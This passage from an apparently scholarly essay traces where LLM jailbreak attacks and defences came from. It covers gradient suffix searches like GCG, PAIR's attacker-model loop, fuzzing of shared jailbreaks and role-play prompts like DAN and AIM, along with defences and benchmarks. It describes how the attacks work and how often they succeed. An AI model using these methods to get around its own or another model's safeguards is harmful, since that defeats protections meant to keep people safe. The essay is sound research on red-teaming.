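Their program doesn't swap tokens one at a time. For each position in the text, it keeps a set of probabilities covering the whole vocabulary, adjusts the probabilities with gradients, and then draws complete texts from them. The technique for making random draws compatible with gradients, called Gumbel-softmax, came from a 2016 paper on machine learning in general. But the loss came from images. It is called a margin loss, and Guo and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack for it:

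max(score of the right label − highest score of any other label + k, 0).

The loss reaches zero once a wrong label scores at least k higher than the right one. If the right label scores 3, the best wrong label scores 1 and k is 2, the loss is 4. If an attack raises the wrong label's score to 5, the loss is zero, and raising the score further can't reduce it.

PEZ has different origins. Wen and colleagues wanted to find prompts that would make an image generator imitate a given picture. Their program keeps a list of embeddings that needn't match any real token. At each step it finds the nearest real tokens, measures the gradient there, and uses it to adjust the list. They credit this approach to research on quantised networks, whose weights can take only a few values. Their reference list includes no attacks on ordinary image classifiers. The closest work they cite is a study of an image generator's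 safety filter. They warned that such a search could be misused to get around filters that ban particular words.

*Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) calls PEZ "a version of projected gradient descent", which is also the name of the attack that Mądry and others used on images. But projection has a different purpose in each. Mądry's attack uses it to bring a picture back within the permitted distance of the original, while PEZ uses it to find the nearest real words. The shared name is therefore weak evidence that one came from the other. Prompt search also has many uses unrelated to attacks. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, uses PEZ as a baseline for writing prompts that help a model classify pictures.

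GBDA and PEZ both worked poorly against chatbots. In the GCG paper's test of 100 harmful requests, GBDA got Vicuna to comply with 4% and PEZ with 11%, while AutoPrompt reached 95%. These results aren't evidence against the margin loss, because Zou and colleagues set the same target replies for every program. The kind of search is a likelier explanation. GBDA and PEZ gradually adjust continuous numbers, as image attacks do, and turn the result into words, while AutoPrompt and GCG replace whole tokens and check the effect. This is a single comparison, run by the team behind GCG, which scored highest, but it fits the claim by Nasr and others that methods modelled on image attacks did poorly on language models.

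### Where each part of GCG came from

GCG has six parts when the search is broken down into steps.

| Part of GCG | Source that Zou and colleagues credit | That source's own source | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: make the reply begin by agreeing | Handwritten jailbreaks; the 2023 papers led by Wei and by Carlini | Chatbot users; experiments with altered pictures | Mostly handwritten jailbreaks |
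| Gradient ranking of possible tokens | HotFlip and AutoPrompt | AutoPrompt credits the triggers, which build on HotFlip; HotFlip cites nobody | Text attacks, using an approximation that image attacks share |
| Exact checking of a short list | AutoPrompt | The triggers, whose authors note a similar suggestion by He and Glass | Text attacks |
| Considering every position at each step | None; they present it as their own change to AutoPrompt | Greedy coordinate descent, a general optimisation method | General optimisation |
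| Many prompts | None at that step; image and text precedents in related work | AutoPrompt and the triggers, which adapt universal image perturbations | Image attacks, by way of text |
| Many models | None at that step | The triggers average the gradients of two models, without a citation | Unclear; both fields had precedents |

The main difference between GCG's search and AutoPrompt's is that AutoPrompt picks one position and looks for the best token to put there, while GCG compares candidates from all positions. This change, which Zou and colleagues call seemingly minor, accounts for most of GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt on the harder tests.

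The account that traces gradient ranking and exact checking to natural language processing passes the test described earlier. AutoPrompt's search came from the triggers paper, whose search came from HotFlip, and none of these papers credits image research for it. Exact checking also solves a problem that image attackers mostly don't have, because they can make their steps as small as they like.

The account doesn't hold for the use of many prompts. Zou and colleagues don't say where they got this idea, so the link is uncertain. But AutoPrompt had already searched for tokens that worked on every input, and the trigger paper cites the image research it drew on.

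### Are gradients common property?

The resemblance between HotFlip's formula and the fast gradient sign method may not be evidence that one came from the other. The first-order estimate is elementary calculus, and researchers train almost every neural network with gradients, so anyone who wanted to know which character to change could have derived the formula without reading about images.

Text attackers have also come up with similar methods without citing one another. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presented a text attack that, like GBDA, is based on the Gumbel distribution. Guo and colleagues published GBDA three years later without citing that paper. They may have had the idea independently or left out a paper they knew. Even this close a similarity doesn't prove that one attack borrowed from the other, and the looser similarity between HotFlip and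 an image attack is weaker evidence still.

A shared detail that the problem doesn't require is better evidence that a text attack came from image research. GBDA's margin loss is one such detail, since other losses would have worked, and Guo and colleagues say where they found it. Universality is another, because an attacker can fool a text classifier without using the same string on every input. HotFlip's formula has no such detail. It lacks the most distinctive part of the fast gradient sign method, which is using only the direction of each slope and not its size.

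The objection is right about the formula, but it doesn't rule out image research's influence on HotFlip. By 2017 image researchers had popularized keeping a model fixed and following the gradient to an input on which it fails. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe their method in much the same terms. They open with Goodfellow's definition, and they limit the attack to a set distance from the original text, as image researchers do with pictures. They probably took at least the framing from image research, though Lowd's work on spam filters shows that they had another tradition to draw on. There is no documented evidence that the search itself came from image research.

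## What do papers on jailbreaks in ordinary language cite?

Most jailbreaks that people share online are readable. They give the model a role to play, a story to continue or a reason to ignore its rules, and people can write them without computing gradients. Image research should therefore be less relevant to these jailbreaks than to adversarial suffixes.

Two of the most influential papers on readable jailbreaks appeared in 2023. In *Jailbroken*, Wei and colleagues tried to explain why jailbreaks work and used the explanation to design new ones. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, by Chao, Robey and colleagues, presented PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which one language model writes jailbreaks to use against another.

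| Paper and version | All references | Image-domain robustness | Text attacks and prompt search | Alignment training and theory | Alignment-community red-teaming | Informal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, July 2023 | 58 | 1 | 3 | 10–11 | 2 | 16 |
| Chao and colleagues, October 2023 | 41 | 9–10 | 6–7 | 4–5 | 2 | 0 |

Informal sources here are forum posts, tweets, blogs, news stories and a website for sharing jailbreaks. The column leaves out six web pages and posts by AI companies on Wei's list. The ranges allow for borderline works, such as Carlini's 2023 paper on attacking chatbots with both text and pictures.

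Image research makes up 2% of Wei's references and 22% to 24% of Chao's. Chao's share is higher than Redwood's and not far below the GCG paper's 29%. Yet neither Wei's team nor Chao's credits image research with any part of its attacks.

### Forum posts on a reference list

The 16 informal sources make up 28% of Wei's list. They include five tweets, two Reddit posts, two blog posts, two news stories and three posts on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the risks of advanced AI. The other two are links to Jailbreak Chat, a site where users voted on which jailbreaks worked best.

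Wei and colleagues cite nine of these sources only to show that jailbreaks had attracted attention online and in the press. They cite the other seven when explaining or testing attacks. They took four attacks from Jailbreak Chat and credit a LessWrong post for the idea of having the model itself disguise a harmful request. The remaining posts illustrate techniques, including DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a role-play prompt that a Reddit user posted in December 2022.

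The most effective of the users' attacks, a role-play prompt called AIM, got GPT-4 to comply with 75% of the 32 requests in the main test. Only one of the team's own attacks, a combination of several techniques, did better, at 94%. But AIM never worked against Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and Wei and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. As part of their evidence, they cite the 2022 paper by Ganguli and others, in which Anthropic's staff described attacks of that kind.

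That paper also supplied half of the 32 requests, so Wei and colleagues use it both as material and as evidence about the target. They cite DeepMind's 2022 paper only as background. Neither red-teaming paper supplied an attack.

One component did come from computer security. In February 2023 Daniel Kang and others applied standard security attacks to language models, and Wei and colleagues later adapted their trick of splitting up suspicious words. Reddit users were sharing a similar trick, called "token smuggling", at about the same time, so even this component may not have come from research alone.

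### Why safety training fails

Most of the 30 methods Wei and colleagues tested were based on two hypotheses about safety training, which they call competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. For example, the attacker can tell the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. The model tends to follow this instruction because it looks harmless. Text that starts by agreeing seldom turns into a refusal, so the model then tends to go on to answer the harmful request.

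An example with invented numbers shows why the opening of a reply matters so much. Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request by agreeing 1% of the time, and then answers in 90% of those cases. The chance of a harmful answer is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9%. If a prompt raises the chance of agreement to 50%, the chance of a harmful answer rises to 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, even though the model is no more likely than before to answer once it has agreed.

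The team checked this by changing the opening that the prompt called for. GPT-4 complied with 22% of requests (seven) when the opening was agreeable and 6% (two) when it was a plain greeting. These counts are small, so the result is suggestive at best. GCG relies on the same effect.

Mismatched generalisation arises because a model learns far more from its initial training than its safety training covers. For instance, it may learn to read an obscure encoding without being trained to refuse requests written in it, so it may not refuse a harmful request that an attacker has encoded. A more capable model can be easier to attack this way. In one such test, GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests, while GPT-3.5 complied with 3%, mainly because it couldn't read the encoding.

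Wei and colleagues cite no robustness research when they set out both hypotheses. Earlier, they cite a general survey of adversarial attacks once, when they discuss how jailbreaks differ from adversarial examples.

Mismatched generalisation has a precedent in earlier machine-learning research. Researchers had long known that models do badly on inputs unlike their training data, and had found that adversarial training mostly protects an image classifier against the kind of attack it was trained on. Safety training that works in plain English but not in code fails in a similar way. However, a classifier can mislabel a strange picture without understanding anything about it, whereas this kind of jailbreak only works if the model understands the request, and that dependence on the model's capabilities seems to be new.

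A precedent for competing objectives is harder to find. The nearest one in image research is that adversarial training often makes a classifier worse at ordinary pictures. This is a problem for the developer, but an attacker can't exploit it by asking the classifier to be more accurate. An attacker can get a chatbot to act against its own training because it follows instructions, which an ordinary classifier doesn't do.

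Alignment research contributed more to this part of the paper than a count of functions would suggest. Wei and colleagues cite papers from OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how developers train chatbots, which makes those papers targets under the six codes, but they also worked out their attacks from that explanation. For example, they point out that OpenAI's training method penalises a model for drifting too far from its original version, much as DeepMind penalised its red model. Safety training therefore conflicts from the start with what the model learned earlier, and making the model larger won't remove the conflict. Zou and colleagues did not need to know how safety training works, because GCG would search for an agreeable opening in any model whose gradients they could compute.

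### Where users got their ideas

If chatbot users invented these jailbreaks, they may still have learned from researchers. The best evidence on this comes from *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), for which Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, mostly for fun, in December 2022 and January 2023. The participants included a game designer, an artist, several professors, professional security testers and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm.

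Most participants had learned from one another. They traded screenshots and prompts on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, and one estimated that the active group on Twitter was "at most like a dozen people". Another, who worked on a professional red team, said the team had started with an academic framework for attacking machine-learning systems, then went "back to square one" and did "what literally every Twitter user has been doing". The older tools were for systems that output a number, but this team had to judge text.

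That recollection is direct evidence against the image account, at least for handwritten attacks, because the team had the older methods and dropped them. But it comes from one person, and Inie and colleagues withheld even the participant's number to protect that person's identity.

The participants borrowed freely from outside machine learning. They compared their work to improvised theatre, used tricks for persuading people, and wrote scenes in which the forbidden behaviour would be acceptable. Some asked for a little and then gradually for more. Inie and colleagues note that researchers described this as the "foot-in-the-door" technique in a 2024 jailbreak paper. The participants were using it more than a year before that paper.

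Others used ideas from computing. One compared knowing a chatbot's hidden instructions to knowing a model's weights, as an attacker does in the white-box attacks of older research. Several used prompt injection, the clearest example of a security idea among the techniques that users shared. It puts new instructions into text that a system is supposed to treat as data. Inie and colleagues trace it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the website runs them.

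The participants didn't think of themselves as continuing a red-teaming tradition. When asked what they called the activity, six said "prompt engineering" and four said "red teaming". Participants also used at least 18 less common terms, including "alchemy". Inie and colleagues chose the term "red teaming" after analysing the interviews.

Inie and colleagues cite image research only as background. They cite a 2018 paper about pictures that fool both people and computers as their source for tiny changes that people can't detect, a strange choice that suggests the citation was a formality.

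The interviews are clearly biased, because Inie and colleagues looked for people who were active in online discussions and then asked them to recommend others. It isn't surprising that these participants valued online discussion. People who worked alone or inside a company were less likely to be included. For *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), another team avoided part of this problem by asking 92 people of varied backgrounds to write jailbreaks. People without special training could do it, as Inie and colleagues also report, and one of the three main approaches was to imitate existing jailbreaks. The paper also cites jailbreak-sharing pages and news stories.

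Users and alignment researchers overlap more than the rival accounts imply. One of Inie's participants wanted to show that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't have powerful AI under control, which is a typical alignment worry. Zvi Mowshowitz and Kai Greshake, two participants whom Inie and colleagues thank by name, also wrote works that Wei cites. Mowshowitz's is a LessWrong post about people jailbreaking ChatGPT on the day of its release. The alignment community therefore helped spread early jailbreaks through informal posts, even though its published red-teaming papers supplied none of Wei's attacks.

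Computer security researchers were quick to study the jailbreaks that users had written. Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at a German centre for information security, describe the strategies in their collection of 1,405 jailbreaks with terms such as "privilege escalation", which normally means gaining more access to a computer than its owner allowed. The researchers chose these terms, though, and someone who asks a chatbot to play a character with no rules needn't have heard of privilege escalation. The study shows that security terms are useful for describing jailbreaks, but it is weaker evidence that users got their ideas from computer security.

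### From forum posts to fuzzing

Writing jailbreaks by hand is slow, and developers can train a model to refuse the well-known ones. In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found a jailbreak that worked on one version of ChatGPT but failed on an updated one, then got it working again by adding some text. They concluded that a program should search for such variations.

Yu and colleagues based GPTFUZZER on fuzzing, a way of testing software that Barton Miller and others introduced in 1990. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it crash. Yu and colleagues followed a popular fuzzer called AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), which keeps a pool of useful inputs called seeds. It picks a seed, alters it, runs the program on the altered version and adds that version to the pool if something interesting happens. GPTFUZZER does the same with jailbreaks, starting with ones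 that people had posted on the internet. A language model alters them, and another model judges whether the target's reply is harmful.

The program also has to decide which seed to try next. One of its options is a formula that recent fuzzers had already adopted from research on the "bandit problem", named after slot machines. A gambler wants to play the machine that pays best, but can only find out which one that is by playing them all. The formula gives each machine the score

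r + c√(2 ln N / (n + 1)),

where r is the machine's average payout so far, N is the number of plays on all machines, n is the number of plays on this one, and c sets how much the gambler values exploring. Suppose that N is 100 and c is 0.5. A machine that has paid 0.6 on average over 40 plays scores 0.6 + 0.24 = 0.84. One that has paid only 0.4 over three plays scores 0.4 + 0.76 = 1.16, so the gambler tries it again. After more plays its bonus shrinks, and it has to compete on its average.

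Yu and colleagues worried that this formula would still favour the descendants of one early success, so they designed a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, another method that fuzzers already used, to keep the pool more varied. They report success rates of over 90% against ChatGPT and Llama 2, even when all the initial seeds had failed.

Some parts of AFL didn't carry over. AFL favours inputs that are likely to make a program run new parts of its code, and an outsider can't see anything comparable in a commercial chatbot. A crash is also easy to recognise, whereas a person or a program has to judge whether a reply is harmful. But Yu and colleagues say their system mirrors the steps of fuzzing, and the loop they borrowed organises the whole attack. Under the rule set out earlier, the loop counts as a component from security and software testing, and it is the strongest support so far for the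 security version of the fourth account. The paper also supports the version about users, because its raw material came from them.

Shen and colleagues also found evidence that varying a jailbreak matters. By November 2023, OpenAI had updated ChatGPT so that 71% of the jailbreaks they had collected worked less than a tenth of the time. Rewording the most effective ones raised their success rate again. A defence that recognises particular jailbreaks gives an attacker a reason to generate new versions, for example with a fuzzer.

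*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026), a more recent paper in this line, cites AFL itself, earlier work on using language models to fuzz other software, and a later attempt to speed up the fuzzing of chatbots. It also cites PAIR and Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant.

### A search for variety

DeepMind's researchers found in 2022 that a model rewarded for successful attacks tends to repeat one that works. Samvelyan and others took a different approach to this problem in *Rainbow Teaming* (2024). They say that their method "builds directly on MAP-Elites", a 2015 algorithm by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune that searches for solutions that are both good and different from each other. Such methods, called quality-diversity search, come from evolutionary computation, which imitates natural selection.

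MAP-Elites sorts solutions into a grid and keeps only the best one in each cell. Someone designing walking robots might sort them by height and weight. The program picks a robot from the grid, changes it slightly, measures the new version and finds its cell. If that cell is empty or holds a slower robot, the new one goes in. A fast, heavy robot therefore can't replace a slower, light one, and the program ends up with a varied collection.

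In Rainbow Teaming, the solutions are prompts, and the grid sorts them by features such as the type of harm and the style of attack. A language model rewrites a prompt from one cell to suit another, and a judge model decides whether the result is better than the prompt already in that cell. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that this should work because a prompt that succeeds for one type of harm may need only small changes to succeed for another. Developers also need varied examples to train a model to resist many kinds of attack.

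Rainbow Teaming's search comes from evolutionary computation, which is not one of the four sources in the rival accounts and falls under "everything else" in the coding scheme. The borrowing is unusually well documented, because *RainbowPlus* (2025), a later extension, prints the original MAP-Elites algorithm next to Rainbow Teaming's version. Rainbow Teaming keeps the grid and the rule for replacing solutions, but adds language models to rewrite and judge the prompts.

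The word "Teaming" in the name links the work to red-teaming, as does its purpose, which is to find a wide range of failures that developers can fix. But its search method comes from outside red-teaming, as does that of GPTFUZZER, which has "Red Teaming" in its subtitle.

### PAIR and its appendix

PAIR is the hardest of these methods to classify. An attacker model is given a description of the harmful answer to elicit and generates a prompt. The target model generates a reply, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. If the attack failed, the attacker model receives the prompt, reply and score as input, then generates a suggested improvement and a new prompt.

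In the October 2023 version, PAIR succeeded on all 50 test requests against Vicuna, on 62% against GPT-4 and on 6% against Claude 2. Successful attacks took between 12 and 34 attempts on average, depending on the target. GCG needed about 256,000 queries for each request, but it succeeded on 54% of requests against Llama 2, compared with 10% for PAIR.

In the first version of their paper, Chao and colleagues cite eight papers on attacking or defending image classifiers, including those by Szegedy, Goodfellow and Mądry. All eight citations are on page 14, in an appendix. The July 2024 version has 55 references, including 12 papers on image classifiers, also all cited on page 14. Both versions cite DeepMind's and Anthropic's red-teaming papers in the body, on page 4 of the first and page 3 of the later one.

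In the first version of the PAIR paper, two paragraphs of the appendix explain adversarial examples and two families of defences without mentioning jailbreaks or language models. This content is stronger evidence than the placement that the citations are only background, and a reader could remove them without losing any information about PAIR. This is the clearest case so far in which readers can learn nothing about a method's origins from a large share of the references.

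The red-teaming citations are a little more relevant to the argument, but they don't credit earlier work either. Chao and colleagues use them to contrast their own method, PAIR, with earlier ones. They cite Anthropic's paper and Facebook's 2019 work on dialogue safety when they say that relying on human annotators is hard to scale and exposes people to toxic material. They cite DeepMind's paper as an automated method that requires "prompt engineering", the careful wording of instructions to a model. That objection is weak, since PAIR also gives its attacker long handwritten instructions, and Chao and colleagues say that success depends on them.

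PAIR's attacker explains what went wrong before trying again. The paper credits this step to "chain-of-thought" prompting, a general technique for getting language models to reason in steps. The step seems to matter, because without it PAIR's success rate against Google's PaLM 2 fell from 72% to 56%, or eight fewer successes on 50 requests. Removing the example attacks from the instructions lowered the rate only to 70%, or one fewer success. PAIR also follows an earlier paper on evaluating chatbots in using a language model as judge, and it takes its requests from the GCG paper.

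In the appendix, Chao and colleagues also describe Automatic Prompt Engineer, which uses a language model to write and select prompts, and say that its iterative version is similar to PAIR. They don't say that PAIR was based on it, but if it was, PAIR and GCG would both be based on tools that weren't built for attacks.

The PAIR paper names social engineering, the practice of tricking people into giving up information or access, as its inspiration, but cites no security research on it. It also cites no forum posts, even though it instructs its attacker to use role-play and other strategies that users had been sharing for months. The July 2024 version does reprint AIM, the jailbreak from Jailbreak Chat. A count of informal references in the first version would be zero, which would almost certainly understate how much PAIR drew on users' work.

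*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) appeared two months after PAIR and presented TAP, which also has an attacker model refine its prompts. TAP discards unpromising prompts before sending them, which reduces the number of queries, and it succeeded on more than 80% of requests against GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Inie and colleagues interviewed one of its authors, Hyrum Anderson, about attacking models by hand, so at least one person worked on both manual and automated attacks.

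PAIR and TAP are the best remaining test of the red-teaming account. If that account is right, later authors should have taken over the idea of using one language model to attack another. DeepMind published the idea 20 months before PAIR, and Chao and colleagues had read the paper, so it probably had some influence on them. But they don't credit it, and their attack works differently. DeepMind's red model wrote questions in bulk and improved through further training, while PAIR's attacker pursues one request, reads each refusal and responds to it. That requires a model that can follow complicated instructions and reason about its mistakes, and by 2023 general research on language models had made such models widely available. The DeepMind paper can reasonably be called a precedent for PAIR, but the evidence that Chao and colleagues built on it is circumstantial.

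## What do jailbreak defences and benchmarks cite?

When GCG appeared in July 2023, hardly anyone had defended a chatbot against an automatic attack. Image researchers had spent a decade defending classifiers and arguing about how to tell whether a defence works. Their research could therefore have supplied ways to defend and test language models, even where it contributed little to the attacks.

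This section compares three papers on defences. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tests several existing kinds of defence against GCG. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts one image defence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic developed for its Claude models. The two benchmarks are *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) and *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024).

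| Paper and version | All references | Image-domain robustness | Share | Red-teaming papers of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, September 2023 | 66 | 22–25 | 33–38% | Anthropic's |
| Robey and colleagues, June 2024 | 89 | 24–35 | 27–39% | None |
| Sharma and colleagues, January 2025 | 50 | 1–2 | 2–4% | DeepMind's and Anthropic's |
| Mazeika and colleagues, February 2024 | 97 | 19–22 | 20–23% | DeepMind's and Anthropic's |
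| Chao and colleagues, October 2024 | 64 | 2–3 | 3–5% | None |

The ranges cover surveys, theoretical papers, papers that tested both images and text, and research on image models that isn't strictly about attacks. The Jain and Mazeika lists each contain one duplicate entry, which the totals leave out.

### Old defences against a new attack

Jain and colleagues write that most defences for image classifiers do one of three things: detect altered pictures, clean pictures up before classification, or train the classifier on attacks. They tried language versions of all three, and say they wanted to test existing methods rather than invent new ones. The plan of the whole study therefore came from image research, a more direct borrowing than any in the GCG paper.

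Their detector measures perplexity, or how surprising a language model finds a piece of text. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(xᵢ)),

where p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. If the model gives every token in a sentence a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. If it gives every token in a string of gibberish a probability of 1/5,000, the perplexity is 5,000. The team rejected any prompt with a higher perplexity than the most surprising of the plain harmful requests in GCG's test set. At most 1% of GCG's prompts got past this filter on any of five models. However, it also rejected about 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it checked the text in short stretches.

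The idea of detecting attacks came from image research, but the use of perplexity did not. An ordinary image classifier assigns probabilities to labels, not to the image itself, whereas every language model of this kind assigns probabilities to text. Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas also posted a perplexity detector in August 2023, so the idea of using perplexity was probably obvious.

Some image defences pass a picture through a model that re-creates it, to try to remove the attacker's changes. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt, which they call a natural analogue. This cut GCG's success rate against Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests with no suffix, but the models did roughly 10% to 15% worse on ordinary instructions. The team also tried splitting words into smaller tokens than usual, a technique from machine translation. That only reduced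 GCG's success rate against Vicuna to 52%, and it made Vicuna slightly more likely to answer harmful requests without a suffix.

Adversarial training, which image researchers generally consider the strongest defence, did worst. It requires new attacks during training. An attack on an image can take between one and five gradient computations, but GCG can take hours to produce one string, so the team instead used attacks that Anthropic's crowdworkers had written in 2022. After this training, GCG still succeeded at least 95% of the time. A harsher version of the training made the model repeat one token over and over.

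The defence combined a procedure from image research with material from red-teaming, and it failed. This isn't strong evidence against adversarial training, since the model never saw a GCG suffix during training.

The results were almost the opposite of those for images, where attackers had beaten detection and cleaning many times. Because of that history, Zou and colleagues had warned two months earlier that detectors would probably fail. Jain and colleagues found that GCG struggled to produce a suffix that was both effective and unsurprising, whereas an attack on images could easily have met two goals at once. They suspected that the search methods for text were weak and might improve. They had drawn on image research for defences to try, but it was a poor guide to what would work in 2023.

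### Smoothing by majority vote

SmoothLLM, whose four authors also worked on PAIR, adapts a defence called randomised smoothing. Mathias Lecuyer and others, and Jeremy Cohen and others, developed it for image classifiers in papers from 2019. Instead of classifying a picture x once, the defender classifies many noisy copies and takes a vote:

g(x) = the label that f(x + noise) gives most often.

Here f is the original classifier and g is the smoothed one. Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that f labels it "dog". The defender makes ten copies and adds different random noise to each. If f labels eight of the copies "cat" and two "dog", g returns the majority label, "cat". This helps because the attack depends on precise pixel values, which the noise disturbs, while the cat is still easy to recognise.

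Smoothing also comes with a guarantee. If there are two labels and the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, no change to the picture smaller than

R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If s is 0.5 and p is 0.8, R is about 0.42. This holds for any classifier and any attack within that size. The drawback is cost, because the defender may need hundreds or thousands of copies to estimate p for a single picture.

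Robey and colleagues noticed that GCG's suffixes are fragile too. Randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce its success rate below 1%. Their program therefore makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters in each, and has the chatbot answer them all. A judge decides whether each reply is a jailbreak, and the program returns one of the replies that match the majority verdict.

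If a is the chance that a changed copy no longer works as a jailbreak, the chance that the defence succeeds with N copies is

Σ C(N, t) aᵗ (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N.

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. When a is 0.8, the defender has an 80% chance of success with one copy, 94% with five and 99% with eleven. But when a is well below a half, adding copies helps the attacker.

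The random changes and the vote come from smoothing, but Robey and colleagues had to alter both. A defender can't add a little noise to a letter, so the program swaps in other characters. A chatbot seldom writes the same paragraph twice, so the program can't count identical replies and instead takes a vote on whether the replies are harmful. The guarantee is also weaker than the one for pictures, because it assumes that a suffix stops working once some number of its characters change. GCG's suffixes seem to fit this assumption, but an attacker could look for suffixes that survive more changes.

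SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate against Vicuna from 98% to below 1%. It was less effective against PAIR, presumably because PAIR's readable prompts still work with a few typing errors. PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 47% against Vicuna and from 50% to 25% against GPT-4. SmoothLLM also reduced performance in ordinary use. In one setting, Llama 2's score on a test of common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

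SmoothLLM acknowledges that randomised smoothing influenced the definition of its method, so randomised smoothing counts as a component under the six codes. The reference list counted here comes from a revision, but the name SmoothLLM dates from the first version in October 2023, so the acknowledgement wasn't an afterthought.

SmoothLLM's four authors also co-wrote the PAIR paper, which cites image research heavily too, but they built only the defence from that research. Familiarity with the field may explain why both papers cite it, but it can't explain this difference. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) moves further from image methods by replacing random character changes with changes that preserve a prompt's meaning, though it still describes its defence as based on randomised smoothing.

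### Anthropic's filters

Sharma and colleagues added two classifiers to Claude. One checks the user's message, and the other scores the reply as Claude writes it and can stop it partway through. To train the classifiers, the team wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model produce examples of each.

Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions about weapons of mass destruction. The team estimates that 183 people took an active part and spent about 4,720 hours in total. No reported jailbreak got the prototype to answer all ten questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. A later version, focused on chemical weapons, blocked 95%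 of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for Claude alone, and refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than Claude alone did.

An image researcher would call this a detector, with some adversarial training added. The paper's reference list contains none of the standard papers on either, and the paper doesn't discuss the ten image detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2017. The only reference clearly about images is a 2023 paper on jailbreaking chatbots with altered pictures, cited in the opening lines as one of six examples of jailbreaks.

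Sharma and colleagues credit DeepMind's 2022 red-teaming paper with part of their method. They gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreaks, had it write new ones, and trained the classifiers on the results. This is the clearest example so far of a paper taking a component from that work, and the component is used in a defence. Ethan Perez, who led the DeepMind paper, also supervised the early stages of the Anthropic project. His involvement made a citation more likely, but it also makes it more plausible that this part of the method came from the earlier paper.

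The team compares its filters with the moderation classifiers of OpenAI and Meta, and takes the idea of stacking imperfect layers of protection from James Reason's 1990 book *Human Error*. It does not cite Facebook's 2019 filter or Redwood's classifier for violent stories, although both were trained on attacks. In the acknowledgements, the team thanks Javier Rando, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, so it at least had access to advice from that field.

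### Two ways to build a benchmark

RobustBench is a benchmark that ranks image classifiers by how well they withstand attack. Chao and colleagues cite it as an example of what jailbreak research lacked, and they built the JailbreakBench leaderboard from its code. They take their rule for testing defences from a 2020 paper by Florian Tramèr and others, which is their only other clear citation of work on images.

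Mazeika and colleagues cite many more image papers in HarmBench, but mostly to distinguish their work from them. Fifteen of these papers are about attacking or defending ordinary image classifiers, and 14 of those, including RobustBench, appear only in an appendix on how such attacks differ from automated red-teaming. According to the appendix, an image attacker makes a small change to an existing input and keeps its meaning, while a red-teamer may write anything. Mazeika and colleagues say they follow DeepMind's 2022 paper and the GCG paper in defining the task.

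As a benchmark, JailbreakBench draws more on image research than HarmBench does, although a coder who only counted references would conclude that HarmBench draws on it far more.

The fifteenth paper, *Adversarial training for free!* (2019) by Ali Shafahi and others, is an exception. It showed how to train image classifiers on attacks with little extra computation. Mazeika and colleagues drew on it for a defence they published with the benchmark. The defence keeps a pool of GCG prompts and improves a few of them at each training step, instead of starting every attack from scratch. This eased the computing demands that had defeated Jain and colleagues. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% against the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The model gained less protection against PAIR and TAP, which work differently from GCG. Image researchers had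 seen the same weakness in adversarial training.

The two benchmarks also differ in how they score replies and in their threat models, meaning their assumptions about what an attacker knows and may do.

| | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 harmful, each with a harmless counterpart | 510 harmful, 110 of them with a picture |
| Limit on how far a prompt may differ from the request | None | None |
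| Attacks | Anyone may submit one and tailor it to a defence | 18 methods, run in a standard way on 33 models |
| Main kind of defence | Programs wrapped around a model | Training inside the model |
| Judge | Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) with written instructions | Llama 2 (13 billion) with extra training, plus a text-matching program for copyright |
| Length of reply | 150 tokens | 512 tokens |

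JailbreakBench and HarmBench both drop the limit that image researchers place on how much an attacker can change an image. JailbreakBench keeps that field's practice of stating how much the attacker can see. People who submit an attack must say whether it uses the model's internal workings, only its replies, or prompts developed on a different model. HarmBench gives more weight to running every attack under identical conditions, which makes comparisons fairer but leaves less room for an attacker who studies one defence closely.

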